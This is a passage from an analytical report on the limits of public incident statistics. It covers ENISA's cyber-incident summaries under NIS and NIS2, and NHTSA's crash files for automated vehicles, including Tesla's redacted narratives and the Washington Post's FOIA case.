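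In practice, the summaries seem to contain much more than totals. ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual* instructs national officials to create one record per incident, by hand or by uploading a file with one row per incident. Each record gives the date, the sectors and countries affected, the estimated number of users, the duration and the root cause. It also has free-text fields for details such as a description of the vulnerability. At the end of the quarter, the officials select the records for the quarterly report and submit it.

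The manual describes no field for the company's name, so these records are anonymized only in that they hide the company. ENISA can still see which country each record comes from, because officials file them on their own country's page. The records are also not aggregates in the ordinary sense. ENISA's *CIRAS*, a data protection record last updated in February 2024, describes the incident reports in the database as classified and accessible only to the country concerned.

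| Output | Frequency | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| National summaries | Every three months | ENISA |
| ENISA's findings | Every six months | Cooperation Group and CSIRTs network |
| Charts in CIRAS | Always online | The public |
| Separate reports on telecoms, trust services and the NIS Directive | Yearly, now discontinued | The public |
| Annual report under NIS2 | Yearly | Unclear |

The public charts show only EU-wide figures. The Cooperation Group also published yearly summaries of incidents under the NIS Directive. The European Commission's *NIS Cooperation Group* page lists the summaries for 2019 to 2023, and one for 2024 followed.

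ENISA says it issued its last separate reports on telecoms, trust services and the NIS Directive in 2025, which explains why no telecom report covering 2025 has appeared. Under the new arrangement, ENISA presents findings twice a year and produces one annual report. If only officials can see the annual report, the public will have to rely mainly on the charts.

### 1,276 incidents in 2024

Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025) reports that the Cooperation Group's summary for 2024 lists 1,276 incidents, 18 percent more than in 2023 and 69 percent more than in 2020. Those increases imply about 1,080 incidents in 2023 and 755 in 2020. System failures made up 51 percent of the 2024 incidents, malicious actions 37 percent and human errors 11 percent. Health, energy and transport had the most incidents.

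The count is weak evidence that threats to critical infrastructure are intensifying. Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that advises companies on such risks, draws that conclusion, and it may be right. But about half the incidents were system failures, which are not threats in the usual sense. The count also comes without an exposure figure, such as the number of companies that had to report. That number may have grown during the year, because countries had to put NIS2 into national law by October 2024.

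The three main categories of root cause cover 99 percent of the incidents, but the exact technical cause was unknown in more than 70 percent of cases. For most incidents, officials recorded that a system had failed or that somebody had attacked it, but not how. Alvarez & Marsal attributes this to complex infrastructure and the difficulty of investigating incidents. Some companies may also never have found the cause, or nobody may have updated the first report. Engineers can learn little from these figures about which failures to prevent.

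### Trust services: 44 incidents from twelve countries

The trust services figures show how much a total can swing from year to year when few countries and companies contribute to it. *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counts 44 incidents in 2024, down 30 percent from 63 in 2023. ENISA's *Annual Report* (2024) on the same sector reported an 80 percent increase in 2023, which implies about 35 incidents in 2022.

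Much of the fall, and perhaps all of it, comes from missing data. All 27 EU members and three other countries sent reports for 2023, but six EU members had not sent theirs for 2024 by the time of writing. The number of incidents per participating country fell by 13 percent, from 2.1 to 1.8, and the true decrease may be smaller. If the six missing countries had 19 incidents between them, or about three each, there was no decrease at all. That is quite possible, because 12 of the 24 participating countries reported no incidents and the other 12 averaged almost four. Naydenov and colleagues point out the missing reports several times, but they still list the decrease as a key finding.

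User hours lost fell even more steeply, from 3,184 million to 618 million. Malicious actions account for the whole fall:

$$\text{malicious actions:}\quad 571 - 3{,}140 = -2{,}569$$

$$\text{everything else:}\quad (618 - 571) - (3{,}184 - 3{,}140) = 47 - 44 = +3$$

There were nine malicious incidents in 2023 and six in 2024, so the fivefold improvement depends on only 15 incidents, and possibly on one very bad one. The shares of incidents are just as unstable. With 44 incidents in total, each incident moves a share by more than two percentage points. The share of malicious actions has ranged from 5.6 percent in 2020 to 38.9 percent in 2018.

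The trend in incidents with a large impact looks steadier. ENISA reported at the time that there were 3 in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 12 in 2022, and the number reached 27 in 2024 despite the missing countries. But Naydenov and colleagues also write that countries need a more consistent method for assessing impact, so some of the rise could come from how officials rate incidents.

The small numbers also weaken anonymity. The report withholds the names of providers and countries, but it breaks the incidents down so finely that many of its percentages represent a single incident. There were ten human errors, so the 10 percent that affected timestamps was one incident. Of the six malicious incidents, one involved stolen equipment, and all six affected electronic signatures. Anyone who knows which provider reported that theft can infer that its signature service was affected. A rule requiring at least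 three contributors per cell would have hidden several of these figures.

Someone trying to identify the providers would also have a good list of candidates, because EU countries publish lists of their qualified providers (those that meet stricter legal requirements), and 37 of the 44 incidents affected qualified services. The report describes five incidents individually. In one, somebody leaked credentials for qualified signatures. The provider revoked the certificates and informed the users, who can probably recognize the case.

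Another description is of a provider that disconnected all its systems as a precaution after a ransomware attack, although the attack had not reached the systems behind its trust services. Customers would have noticed that they couldn't sign documents. If the provider had told them only about a technical problem, they could learn of the attack from the report.

Removing country names can't protect a country that is the only one to report incidents. For 2016, the first year of collection, 26 of 27 supervisory bodies reported no incidents, so the European total was one country's total.

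### An Austrian critique of the charts

In early 2026, ENISA presented its CIRAS statistics in slides at a meeting of the CSIRTs network. Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national response team, objected at the meeting and explained why in *Incident Reporting* (2026), a CERT.at blog post dated February 22. He has a mathematical background and makes similar charts from the Austrian data.

Some of the complaints are about presentation. In the chart of incidents over time, most bars cover a year, but the last four each cover a quarter, so a reader who doesn't notice could think incidents had plunged. The chart also has a bar for the whole of 2025, so the quarterly bars don't simply continue the yearly ones. Lendl recommends two charts, one by year and one by month or quarter for the past 6 to 18 months. If the latest year is incomplete, ENISA could add a shaded bar showing the year's projected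 total at the current rate.

The chart also mixes reports made under different laws. For the first eight years, every incident is in the sector "other". Lendl believes that these are the telecom outages, and that the sectors under the NIS Directive appear only from 2020. (The Cooperation Group published a summary of NIS incidents for 2019, so it is unclear whether the chart includes those, and where.) The total can therefore grow because ENISA added reports made under another law to the database. Lendl asks ENISA to label the data by law.

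A harder problem is that NIS2 took effect at different times in different countries. The deadline was October 2024, but ENISA wrote in its June 2026 activity report that only 18 of the 27 member states had notified full or partial adoption into national law. Austria's rules were due to take effect later in 2026, and Lendl wanted to know how many more reports to expect but could not tell from the charts. An invented example shows why. Four countries each receive 10 reports a quarter under the old law and 30 under the new one, and they switch one after another.

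| Quarter | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

In an example with four countries, each country's count jumps once, from 10 to 30, when its law changes. Because the laws change at different times, the total rises steadily and triples within a year, which could be mistaken for a growing danger. Lendl proposes counting time in months from each country's start date instead of by calendar date. The chart would have a thin, unlabelled line for each country and a thick line for all of them together. All four countries would then jump at the same point, and an Austrian official could see what to expect. Lendl suggests doing the same for the original NIS Directive.

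This would be a great improvement, but leaving off the labels wouldn't be enough to hide which country each line represents. A country that started 20 months ago would have a line 20 months long. Start dates are public, so readers could identify any country that was the only one to start in its month. ENISA could avoid this by cutting all the lines at the same length, say twelve months. It could also divide the counts by population, so that the largest countries don't stand out by the height of their lines.

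### Why did malicious actions overtake system failures?

The most serious objection concerns the causes of incidents. For years, system failures were far more common than malicious actions in ENISA's charts, but in 2025 malicious actions suddenly overtook them. Lendl had not seen this pattern in the Austrian data under the NIS Directive, where system failures dominated, and several colleagues at the meeting said the same of their own data. ENISA did not explain the change in the charts or in its presentation.

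Lendl compares this to hospital statistics in which accidents had always been the main reason for emergency treatment, until one year intentional violence caused half the cases. Anyone who presented that at a press conference would be asked whether it had happened in one city or everywhere, and whether the hospitals had changed how they report.

One possible explanation is a change in the mix of reports. In Austria, voluntary reports involve malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones. If ENISA received more voluntary reports in 2025, the share of attacks would rise even if attackers were no more active. The shares for 2024 imply about 650 system failures and 470 malicious actions. If the same incidents had occurred again in 2025, about 180 more voluntary reports of attacks would have made the two categories equal and raised the total by only 14 percent.

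The new form may also have contributed. ENISA launched the second version of CIRAS in 2025, and according to its manual, officials can tick several root causes for one incident, whereas the telecom form allowed only one. If the earlier form for the NIS Directive was similar, an attack that also exposed a system failure would now count in both categories. The number of attacks may also have increased. Lendl thinks NIS2 probably contributed to the change but says the published data can't settle it.

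Lendl would like to see root causes reported separately for significant and other incidents. ENISA should be able to do this easily, because each record in the new system includes the type of incident and whether the report was voluntary or mandatory. A breakdown by sector would also help, because readers could see whether the jump came mostly from one sector and look there for an explanation.

### Differences between countries

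Lendl also doubts that the national figures should be added together. An unnamed medium-sized member state reports even fewer incidents than Austria. A small country with very low reporting thresholds, or with companies that willingly report minor problems, could outweigh several large ones. The European trend would then mostly reflect how that country reports incidents.

To check for this, ENISA could compare the member states on a few measures:

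- the number of reports of each type, relative to population
- the ratio of incidents to significant incidents
- the distribution across sectors
- the distribution of root causes for each type of incident

Ideally, ENISA would put the results on a map. If it can't name the countries, it could still show how widely the 27 values vary. Some differences would be easy to explain, such as more banks in Luxembourg or more digital service providers in the Netherlands. Lendl thinks any other large difference should lead to an investigation, unless it arose because NIS2 started late. Countries can report in different ways, but people who base policy on the totals need to know if they do.

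Lendl writes of the numbers as they stand, "I don't think they are fit for decision making." That seems right for the decisions people would most want to base on them, such as whether to spend more on preventing attacks or on making systems reliable. The charts can still show that a type of incident occurs, and roughly in which sectors.

ENISA does not appear to have replied in public. Its activity report, published four months later, mentions constant upgrades to CIRAS based on feedback but none of these objections. It also says that every respondent to a satisfaction survey rated the platform at least 4 out of 5. These ratings don't contradict the critique, because users could like entering reports on the platform even if its charts were misleading.

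### What the common templates could fix

On May 26, 2026, the Cooperation Group agreed on common templates for companies to report cyber incidents (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026). The Commission presents them mainly as a way to reduce paperwork, but they could also improve the statistics somewhat.

The templates would most clearly improve the data on root causes. If companies in every country answer the same questions and choose from the same list of causes, officials have less to reinterpret before they send the data to ENISA. The templates cannot help explain the 2025 jump, because those reports already exist in the old formats. They may also cause another break in the series, which would be spread over many months, like the effect of NIS2, if countries adopt them at different times.

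They won't help with the time axis or the category "other", which ENISA can fix by redrawing its charts. They also won't change the dates on which national laws took effect. National totals will remain hard to compare, because countries can use the same form and still have different reporting thresholds.

It is also uncertain how consistently countries will use the templates. The Cooperation Group's guidelines are not binding, though Article 23 allows the Commission to set the content and format of notifications by law. *NIS2 and GDPR Reporting Templates*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a proposed EU portal as the complement to such templates. Companies would use the portal to report under NIS2, DORA and other laws in one place. ENISA would have 18 months to build it once the regulation enters into force, according to a working paper from the Council of the European Union. The portal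 could record which law each report falls under, making it easier to label the data as Lendl asks.

ENISA has more direct ways to account for differences between countries. Article 23 lets it issue technical guidance on the contents of the quarterly summaries to make them comparable. ENISA's *Incident reporting* page also describes a tool that collects each country's reporting thresholds by sector and an estimate of how many companies the rules cover. With those estimates, ENISA could publish the number of incidents per thousand companies.

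## NHTSA's public crash files for automated vehicles

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, releases individual crash reports with the company's name attached, whereas ENISA publishes totals and withholds company names. Anyone can download a file of crashes involving self-driving cars or driver assistance systems, pick a manufacturer and count its crashes. But these counts are weak evidence of how safe a company's cars are, because the files leave out how far the cars drove and some companies never hear about many of their crashes.

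### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA collects the reports under Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order). It first issued the order in June 2021 to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It names carmakers such as Ford and Honda, truck makers such as Daimler, developers of self-driving software, and chipmakers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm. Drivers and independent car dealers don't have to report. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

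The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), the kind robotaxis use, does the whole driving task within set conditions, for example in one city and in good weather. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it.

A company has to report a crash only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). If the rule covered only the moment of impact, a crash in which the system shut off two seconds earlier would not appear in the data.

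An incident can count as a crash under the order even if the automated vehicle hits nothing. For example, if the vehicle brakes suddenly and another car swerves into a wall, the incident counts as long as somebody alleges that the braking contributed.

Which crashes companies must report, and how fast, depends on the technology:

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, or an air bag went off | Within five days | Within five days |
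| A tow truck removed a vehicle, but none of the above happened | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably more than $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of up to $1,000, and the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of up to $1,000, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

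Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Injuries, air bag deployments and tows count for any vehicle in the crash, not just the automated one.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be long after it happened. Notice includes a signal from the car, a newspaper article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the claim. If it later learns something materially new about certain items, such as the severity of the injuries, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month, but it doesn't have to seek further details. The duty to update applies only to crashes with a five-day deadline, so the public record of a minor ADS crash may never be updated.

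### What NHTSA publishes, and what it removes

NHTSA publishes three files, which it plans to update every month: one for ADS, one for Level 2, and one for crashes where the company didn't specify which kind of system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page with the downloads, explains that each row gives the name of the company, the make, model and year of the vehicle, the type of road, what the vehicle collided with, and a narrative of the crash. The files reproduce what the companies wrote, apart from redactions and five fields that NHTSA adds. Officials don't recode the causes of the crashes, as they do with outages before these enter ENISA's statistics.

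NHTSA reads the reports to look for safety defects. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that a first review takes 15 minutes for three quarters of the reports and two hours for the rest. For 9,574 reports a year, that is about 6,600 hours, or the work of roughly three full-time employees.

NHTSA anonymizes only the people in the files. It removes the last six digits of the vehicle identification number, which distinguish one car from others of the same model, and gives dates only as a month and year. It also deletes other personal information, for instance from the narratives. Re-identification is still possible because the files include the city, the time of day and the vehicle's speed.

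Companies can't hide their names, but they can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a report as confidential business information: the name of the system's version, whether the vehicle was within the operating conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA reasons that the rest of the form asks for facts that are widely available from the police and its own crash databases.

To redact part of a narrative, a company ticks a box and puts brackets around the words it wants to withhold. It must also email NHTSA a letter explaining why. The public file then shows a redaction notice in place of those words. If the company files its request properly, NHTSA keeps the text confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides whether the redaction is justified. NHTSA tells companies to redact narrowly, but Tesla withholds nearly all of its narratives.

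### How one crash can produce three rows

In an invented example, a robotaxi with a safety driver collides with a delivery van on March 3, 2026, and the van's air bag goes off. Company A, which operates the robotaxi, learns of the crash the same day and files a report on March 6 without knowing whether anyone was hurt. On March 20, a lawyer writes that an ambulance took the van's driver to a hospital, so Company A files an updated version in April.

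Company B made the driving software. Usually only one company has to report a crash, but B's data show that the safety driver took control four seconds before the impact, which Company A did not know. Because this is materially different information, B files a report too.

| Company | Report ID | Report Version | Same Incident ID | Month of crash | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 501 | 1 | K7 | March 2026 | Unknown |
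| A | 501 | 2 | K7 | March 2026 | Treated in a hospital |
| B | 502 | 1 | K7 | March 2026 | Unknown |

The file now has three rows and two reports for one crash. To count crashes, a reader should keep only the latest version of each report and then count each Same Incident ID once. Keeping the first row for each incident would give the right number of crashes but miss the injury. The latest versions of the two reports still disagree because B never heard about the hospital, so the reader has to combine them.

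This method relies on NHTSA recognizing that the two companies are reporting the same crash. If B mistyped the vehicle number, NHTSA might give B's report a different Same Incident ID, and the crash would count twice. NHTSA warns about such errors and says that its own charts may contain duplicates.

Under the current rules, counting updated reports as new crashes would distort the totals only a little. NHTSA expects 333 updates a year to 3,704 Level 2 reports and 112 to 5,425 ADS reports, so this mistake would overstate the Level 2 total by about 9 percent and the ADS total by about 2 percent.

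### Why more reports need not mean more dangerous cars

NHTSA warns against using the files to compare companies, partly because some companies know far more about their crashes than others do. ADS vehicles usually have many sensors and send detailed data to the operator. Level 2 cars generally belong to private owners, and the amount of telemetry (data that the car transmits automatically) varies widely. One manufacturer may learn within minutes that an air bag went off, while another may hear about it weeks later from the owner, or never. The manufacturer with better telemetry will report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe.

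Carmakers can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford collected data on how the system performed, but its telemetry was not designed to transmit crash data. Ford learned of the crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when investigators contacted the company. If a large carmaker can take that long to learn of a death, carmakers probably never learn of many less serious crashes.

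The files also lack any measure of exposure. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these drive. In simplified form, a company's count is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{reported crashes} = \text{miles driven} \times \text{crashes per mile} \times \text{share of crashes the company learns of}$$

Readers want to know the crashes per mile, but the files contain only the result on the left.

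Tesla's numbers show how much this matters. Tesla accounts for roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, by the count of Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an article for the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. That is 5.7 times as many as all other companies together. But suppose that Tesla's customers drove twice as many miles with Level 2 systems as everyone else's combined, and that Tesla learned of 85 percent of its reportable crashes while the others learned of 30 percent of theirs. Even with identical crash rates, Tesla would file

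$$2 \times \frac{0.85}{0.30} \approx 5.7$$

times as many reports as the others. These percentages and mileages are invented, and Tesla's true crash rate could be higher or lower than its competitors'. The 85 percent share can't settle which.

Lambert believes that Tesla's customers drive the most miles with such systems, so he accepts that a high crash count is not necessarily a problem. He still finds it worrying that the monthly count keeps reaching new records, but an increase in miles driven could explain that too.

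Lambert's total is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's. If Tesla's nearly 4,000 crashes are 85 percent of the total since reporting began, all companies together have reported about 4,700. Yet NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and says this matches what it has received under the current rules. Both figures could be right if reports have increased very steeply, or if Lambert removed more duplicates.

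Comparing ADS with Level 2 reports is no more reliable. NHTSA expects more ADS reports than Level 2 reports, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems. Almost half of the expected ADS reports concern minor crashes that a Level 2 manufacturer would not have to report. ADS operators also tend to notice more of their crashes than Level 2 manufacturers do.

Some rows may be wrong. If a driver hits a parked car and claims that the Level 2 system was on, the manufacturer may have to report the crash before it can check the claim. Crashes in which the system was on can also be missing from the files, because the manufacturer has no reason to file a report if the owner doesn't mention the system and the car recorded nothing.

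These rules give companies an incentive to collect less data, since doing so can reduce their crash counts. Consumer Reports therefore wants NHTSA to clarify that a company technically able to receive data from its cars must use it to identify crashes. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source and in any form. That is true, but it doesn't help when no information about a crash reaches the company.

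### Breaks in the series

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment took effect in August 2021, about six weeks after the original order, so there is little earlier data to compare. The definition of a crash has stayed consistent since then.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect in May 2023. It required companies to report a crash within one day if someone died or went to a hospital, or if the crash involved a vulnerable road user. Companies had five days to report other crashes in which a vehicle was towed or an air bag deployed, and until the middle of the next month to report all remaining ADS crashes, however minor.

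The list of companies has changed as well. The 2023 order named about 114 companies, and the list had 106 in 2026. For example, Apple and the robotaxi company Cruise dropped off, and the truck developer Bot Auto joined. An industry total can fall because a company has closed or left the market.

The June 2025 changes affected the statistics more. Companies no longer report crashes involving Level 2 systems if a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to a hospital, no air bag deployed and no vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized NHTSA for dropping these reports while doing nothing about underreporting.

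For ADS, the new $1,000 threshold removed many cases in which another car bumped into a stationary vehicle. NHTSA says that, in its experience with thousands of reports, such "fender benders" are less useful for finding defects. This is plausible for single incidents, but a pattern of them could matter. If a robotaxi often stopped for no reason, other cars might bump into it repeatedly, and the operator would not have to report most of these crashes unless the damage was larger or someone got hurt. Operators also make their own damage estimates.

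A less obvious change is that a crash no longer counts just because a vulnerable road user was allegedly to blame for it, as it did under the 2023 order. A vehicle must now have struck the person. If a cyclist swerves in front of a Level 2 car and the car hits a fence, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash unless someone goes to a hospital or an air bag goes off.

The number of rows per crash has fallen too. Until June 2025, companies had to update every one-day report on the tenth day, so each of the most serious crashes before then should have at least two versions of its report. Every company involved in a crash also had to report it. NHTSA now asks for a second company's report only if it has materially different information. According to NHTSA, the duplicates had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion.

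Suppose that robotaxis have 100 crashes a year, and that in 30 of them another car causes light damage to a stationary robotaxi. Under the old rules, with an average of 1.5 rows per crash, the file would have 150 rows. Under the new ones it would have little more than 70, even though the crashes are the same.

NHTSA also shortened the form and moved all the older data into a separate archive. Its charts used to count a crash as an ADS crash if the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, but they now classify crashes by which system was on. Companies sometimes confused ADS and Level 2 in their earlier reports, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors.

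A few comparisons between the archive and the newer files are still sound, as long as readers first remove extra versions and duplicates.

| What a reader wants to compare | Sound across June 2025? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes with a death, hospital treatment or an air bag deployment | Yes | Companies had to report them before and after |
| All Level 2 crashes | No | Tow-away-only crashes have disappeared |
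| ADS crashes with a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a tow-away | Yes | Companies had to report them before and after |
| ADS crashes with property damage in which the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | Yes, if the reports make clear who struck whom | The $1,000 threshold doesn't apply to them |
| All ADS crashes | No | Many light collisions have disappeared |
| Crashes involving vulnerable road users | Only those in which a vehicle struck the person | The older definition was wider |

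These comparisons are sound only for counts, not for crash rates.

June 2025 is also best left out, because the new rules began on the 16th and NHTSA withholds the day of each crash, so a reader can't sort that month's crashes into before and after. A crash from before the change can appear in the newer file if the company only heard of it later. The first version of a report may also be in the archive and its update in the newer file, and adding up the two files would then count the crash twice.

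NHTSA sometimes considers comparability. It rejected commenters' suggestions to change the 30-second rule partly because a change would make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order.

### The 2026 renewal

A US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it can make companies fill in a form. OMB had last approved this one on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA requested an "extension" in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published on March 4, two days before the approval was due to expire. By late May, the agency was asking for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. That could matter in a dispute over a fine, because companies don't have to answer a request for information that lacks a valid OMB number.

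NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported keeping the order for another three years but asked for changes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the United States, asked for the deadline for urgent reports to be five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused because companies can file early and correct the report later. The association also raised concerns about the definitions of "crash" and "notice" and about NHTSA's estimate of two hours of paperwork per report. One commenter, whom NHTSA doesn't identify, proposed ending Level 2 reports. NHTSA answered that these reports had informed numerous investigations.

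Consumer Reports supported the renewal and asked for fewer redactions. It accepted that some technical details are trade secrets, but argued that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, and that it would continue to review what companies had marked as confidential.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members are the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, also submitted comments (*Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators*, 2026). NHTSA lists AAMVA and the transportation departments of Texas and Virginia among those who raised issues with the reporting requirements. It rejected requests for data on near misses, traffic signals and total mileage, without attributing each request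 to a commenter. NHTSA also told the states that it can't give them the redacted information, so state officials trying to understand a local crash see the same file as everyone else.

NHTSA does not collect mileage because, it says, the order is an early-warning tool and not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Investigators can ask for mileage once they suspect a defect. This makes sense for NHTSA's own work, because a single strange crash can reveal a defect without any rate. But NHTSA also publishes the files with company names, and people will compare the companies even if it advises them not to. Reporting mileage would probably add little work. If each of the 106 companies spent one eight-hour day a year compiling its mileage, the total burden would rise by 848 hours, or about 4 percent.

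NHTSA left the order unchanged and sent the request to OMB, opening another 30 days of comments on May 26. It is unclear whether OMB has approved the request. The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version. NHTSA also plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which may give commenters another chance to ask for mileage data and fewer redactions.

### The announcements of July 2026

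On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a package of measures to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) lists five parts of the package, none of which would change the General Order. The announcement mentions "streamlined crash reporting" as one of NHTSA's recent activities, presumably referring to the 2025 amendment.

Some of the measures could eventually produce better data. NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, provided it keeps reporting data, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026). If those data include mileage and NHTSA publishes them, readers could calculate a crash rate for at least one company. A week before the Zoox decision, the transportation secretary asked Congress for "national data-sharing initiatives", but the passage Fischer quotes gives no details.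 NHTSA is also updating its guidance on how automated vehicles should behave after a crash, though the guidance would not set mandatory standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA's head told Bloomberg that officials want to finalize requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure performance, before the end of President Trump's term (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The crash files don't cover some of the problems behind this effort. In a July 8 letter, NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance but there is no crash, the General Order doesn't require the operator to report it.

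## Tesla's withheld crash descriptions

Readers of NHTSA's crash reports often can't tell what happened. Usually only the company's written narrative explains how a crash came about, and Tesla has withheld that narrative from almost every report on its driver assistance systems.

### How the text disappears

As soon as a company claims confidentiality, NHTSA replaces the narrative with a notice that it "may contain" confidential business information. Readers can't tell whether NHTSA's chief counsel has accepted the claim or hasn't reviewed it yet. The difference has rarely mattered for Tesla, because NHTSA routinely granted its requests, with few exceptions, according to a court ruling summarized in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

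According to Lambert, Tesla has redacted 99.9 percent of its Level 2 crash narratives in every year since 2019. The General Order dates from 2021, so the figures for earlier years either cover crashes that Tesla reported late or are a mistake. That leaves about four public narratives from nearly 4,000 crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs.

Until May 2026, Tesla also withheld every narrative of its robotaxi crashes, the only ADS operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility described their crashes in several paragraphs each. Evidently a company can explain a crash without revealing trade secrets, though Tesla might put more technical detail into its narratives than the others.

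Tesla also claims confidentiality for the data that NHTSA requests after a crash report. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter of December 16 to NHTSA's chief counsel, Tesla asked the agency to keep secret the marked parts of its data on 22 reported crashes. NHTSA had requested the data two weeks earlier. Tesla made the same request for data on eight crashes in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Both letters belong to an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system despite its name. The public can read the letters but not the marked data.

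### The Washington Post's lawsuit

In May 2024, the Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The newspaper wanted the fields that NHTSA withholds and the exact crash locations. The case went to Judge Tanya S. Chutkan in Washington, D.C., according to docket entries on Law360. Tesla joined the case to oppose the release.

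Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its technology works, and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each version, the technology site Engadget reported. In its June 2025 motion, Tesla said competitors would normally have to spend a lot of money to learn such things, according to the summary in *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025).

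This is fairly plausible for the version numbers. If one version had far more crashes than the next, a competitor could guess which change had helped and look into it. But the competitor couldn't be confident without the mileage for each version, which the crash files lack.

In its motion, Tesla also raised concerns about its reputation. It said competitors might draw "speculative conclusions" from reports based on preliminary investigations and use them to promote their own technology at Tesla's expense, and NHTSA agreed.

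That is a weaker reason for secrecy. NHTSA already publishes thousands of crashes under Tesla's name, and people speculate about them because they don't know what happened. Tesla could say in a narrative that it might be wrong, and correct it later. Accepting the argument would also protect a company most when its crashes looked worst. Hurd reads the argument as a worry that the data could deter people from buying Tesla's cars.

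The Washington Post replied that some of the data was not secret, because Tesla drivers can see individual items in a phone app or on the car's touch screen. The court rejected this argument because a driver who sees a few facts about one car does not have the data that Tesla gave the government about all of its crashes.

### The ruling of March 2026

The court ruled on March 25, 2026. NHTSA had relied mainly on Exemption 4 of FOIA, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. To use it, the agency had to show that the company actually and customarily keeps the information private. It also had to show that release would foreseeably cause "genuine harm" to the company's business and so discourage others from submitting similar information.

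| Information | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether a Tesla was within its intended operating conditions | NHTSA did not show that release would cause harm |
| Information that NHTSA withheld for other manufacturers | NHTSA did not justify withholding it |
| Exact locations of crashes | Undecided, because the court needs to know more about the effect on privacy |

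The judge found that releasing the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The facts about harm from releasing the operating conditions remained in dispute. It is unclear whether either side has appealed.

The court considered how Tesla itself treats the information rather than how the industry does, so it didn't hold it against Tesla that GM and Ford publish their narratives. The judge also considered that NHTSA had granted Tesla's requests for years, which gave the company reason to rely on the information staying secret. A company that withholds everything from the start can thus build a record that later protects it in court, and an agency that approves its requests with little resistance strengthens that record.

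However, NHTSA's approval of a confidentiality request wasn't enough for the court. For the other manufacturers, the agency cited their requests and its decisions to grant them, and the court wanted more evidence. Tesla did better because its own submission filled gaps in NHTSA's.

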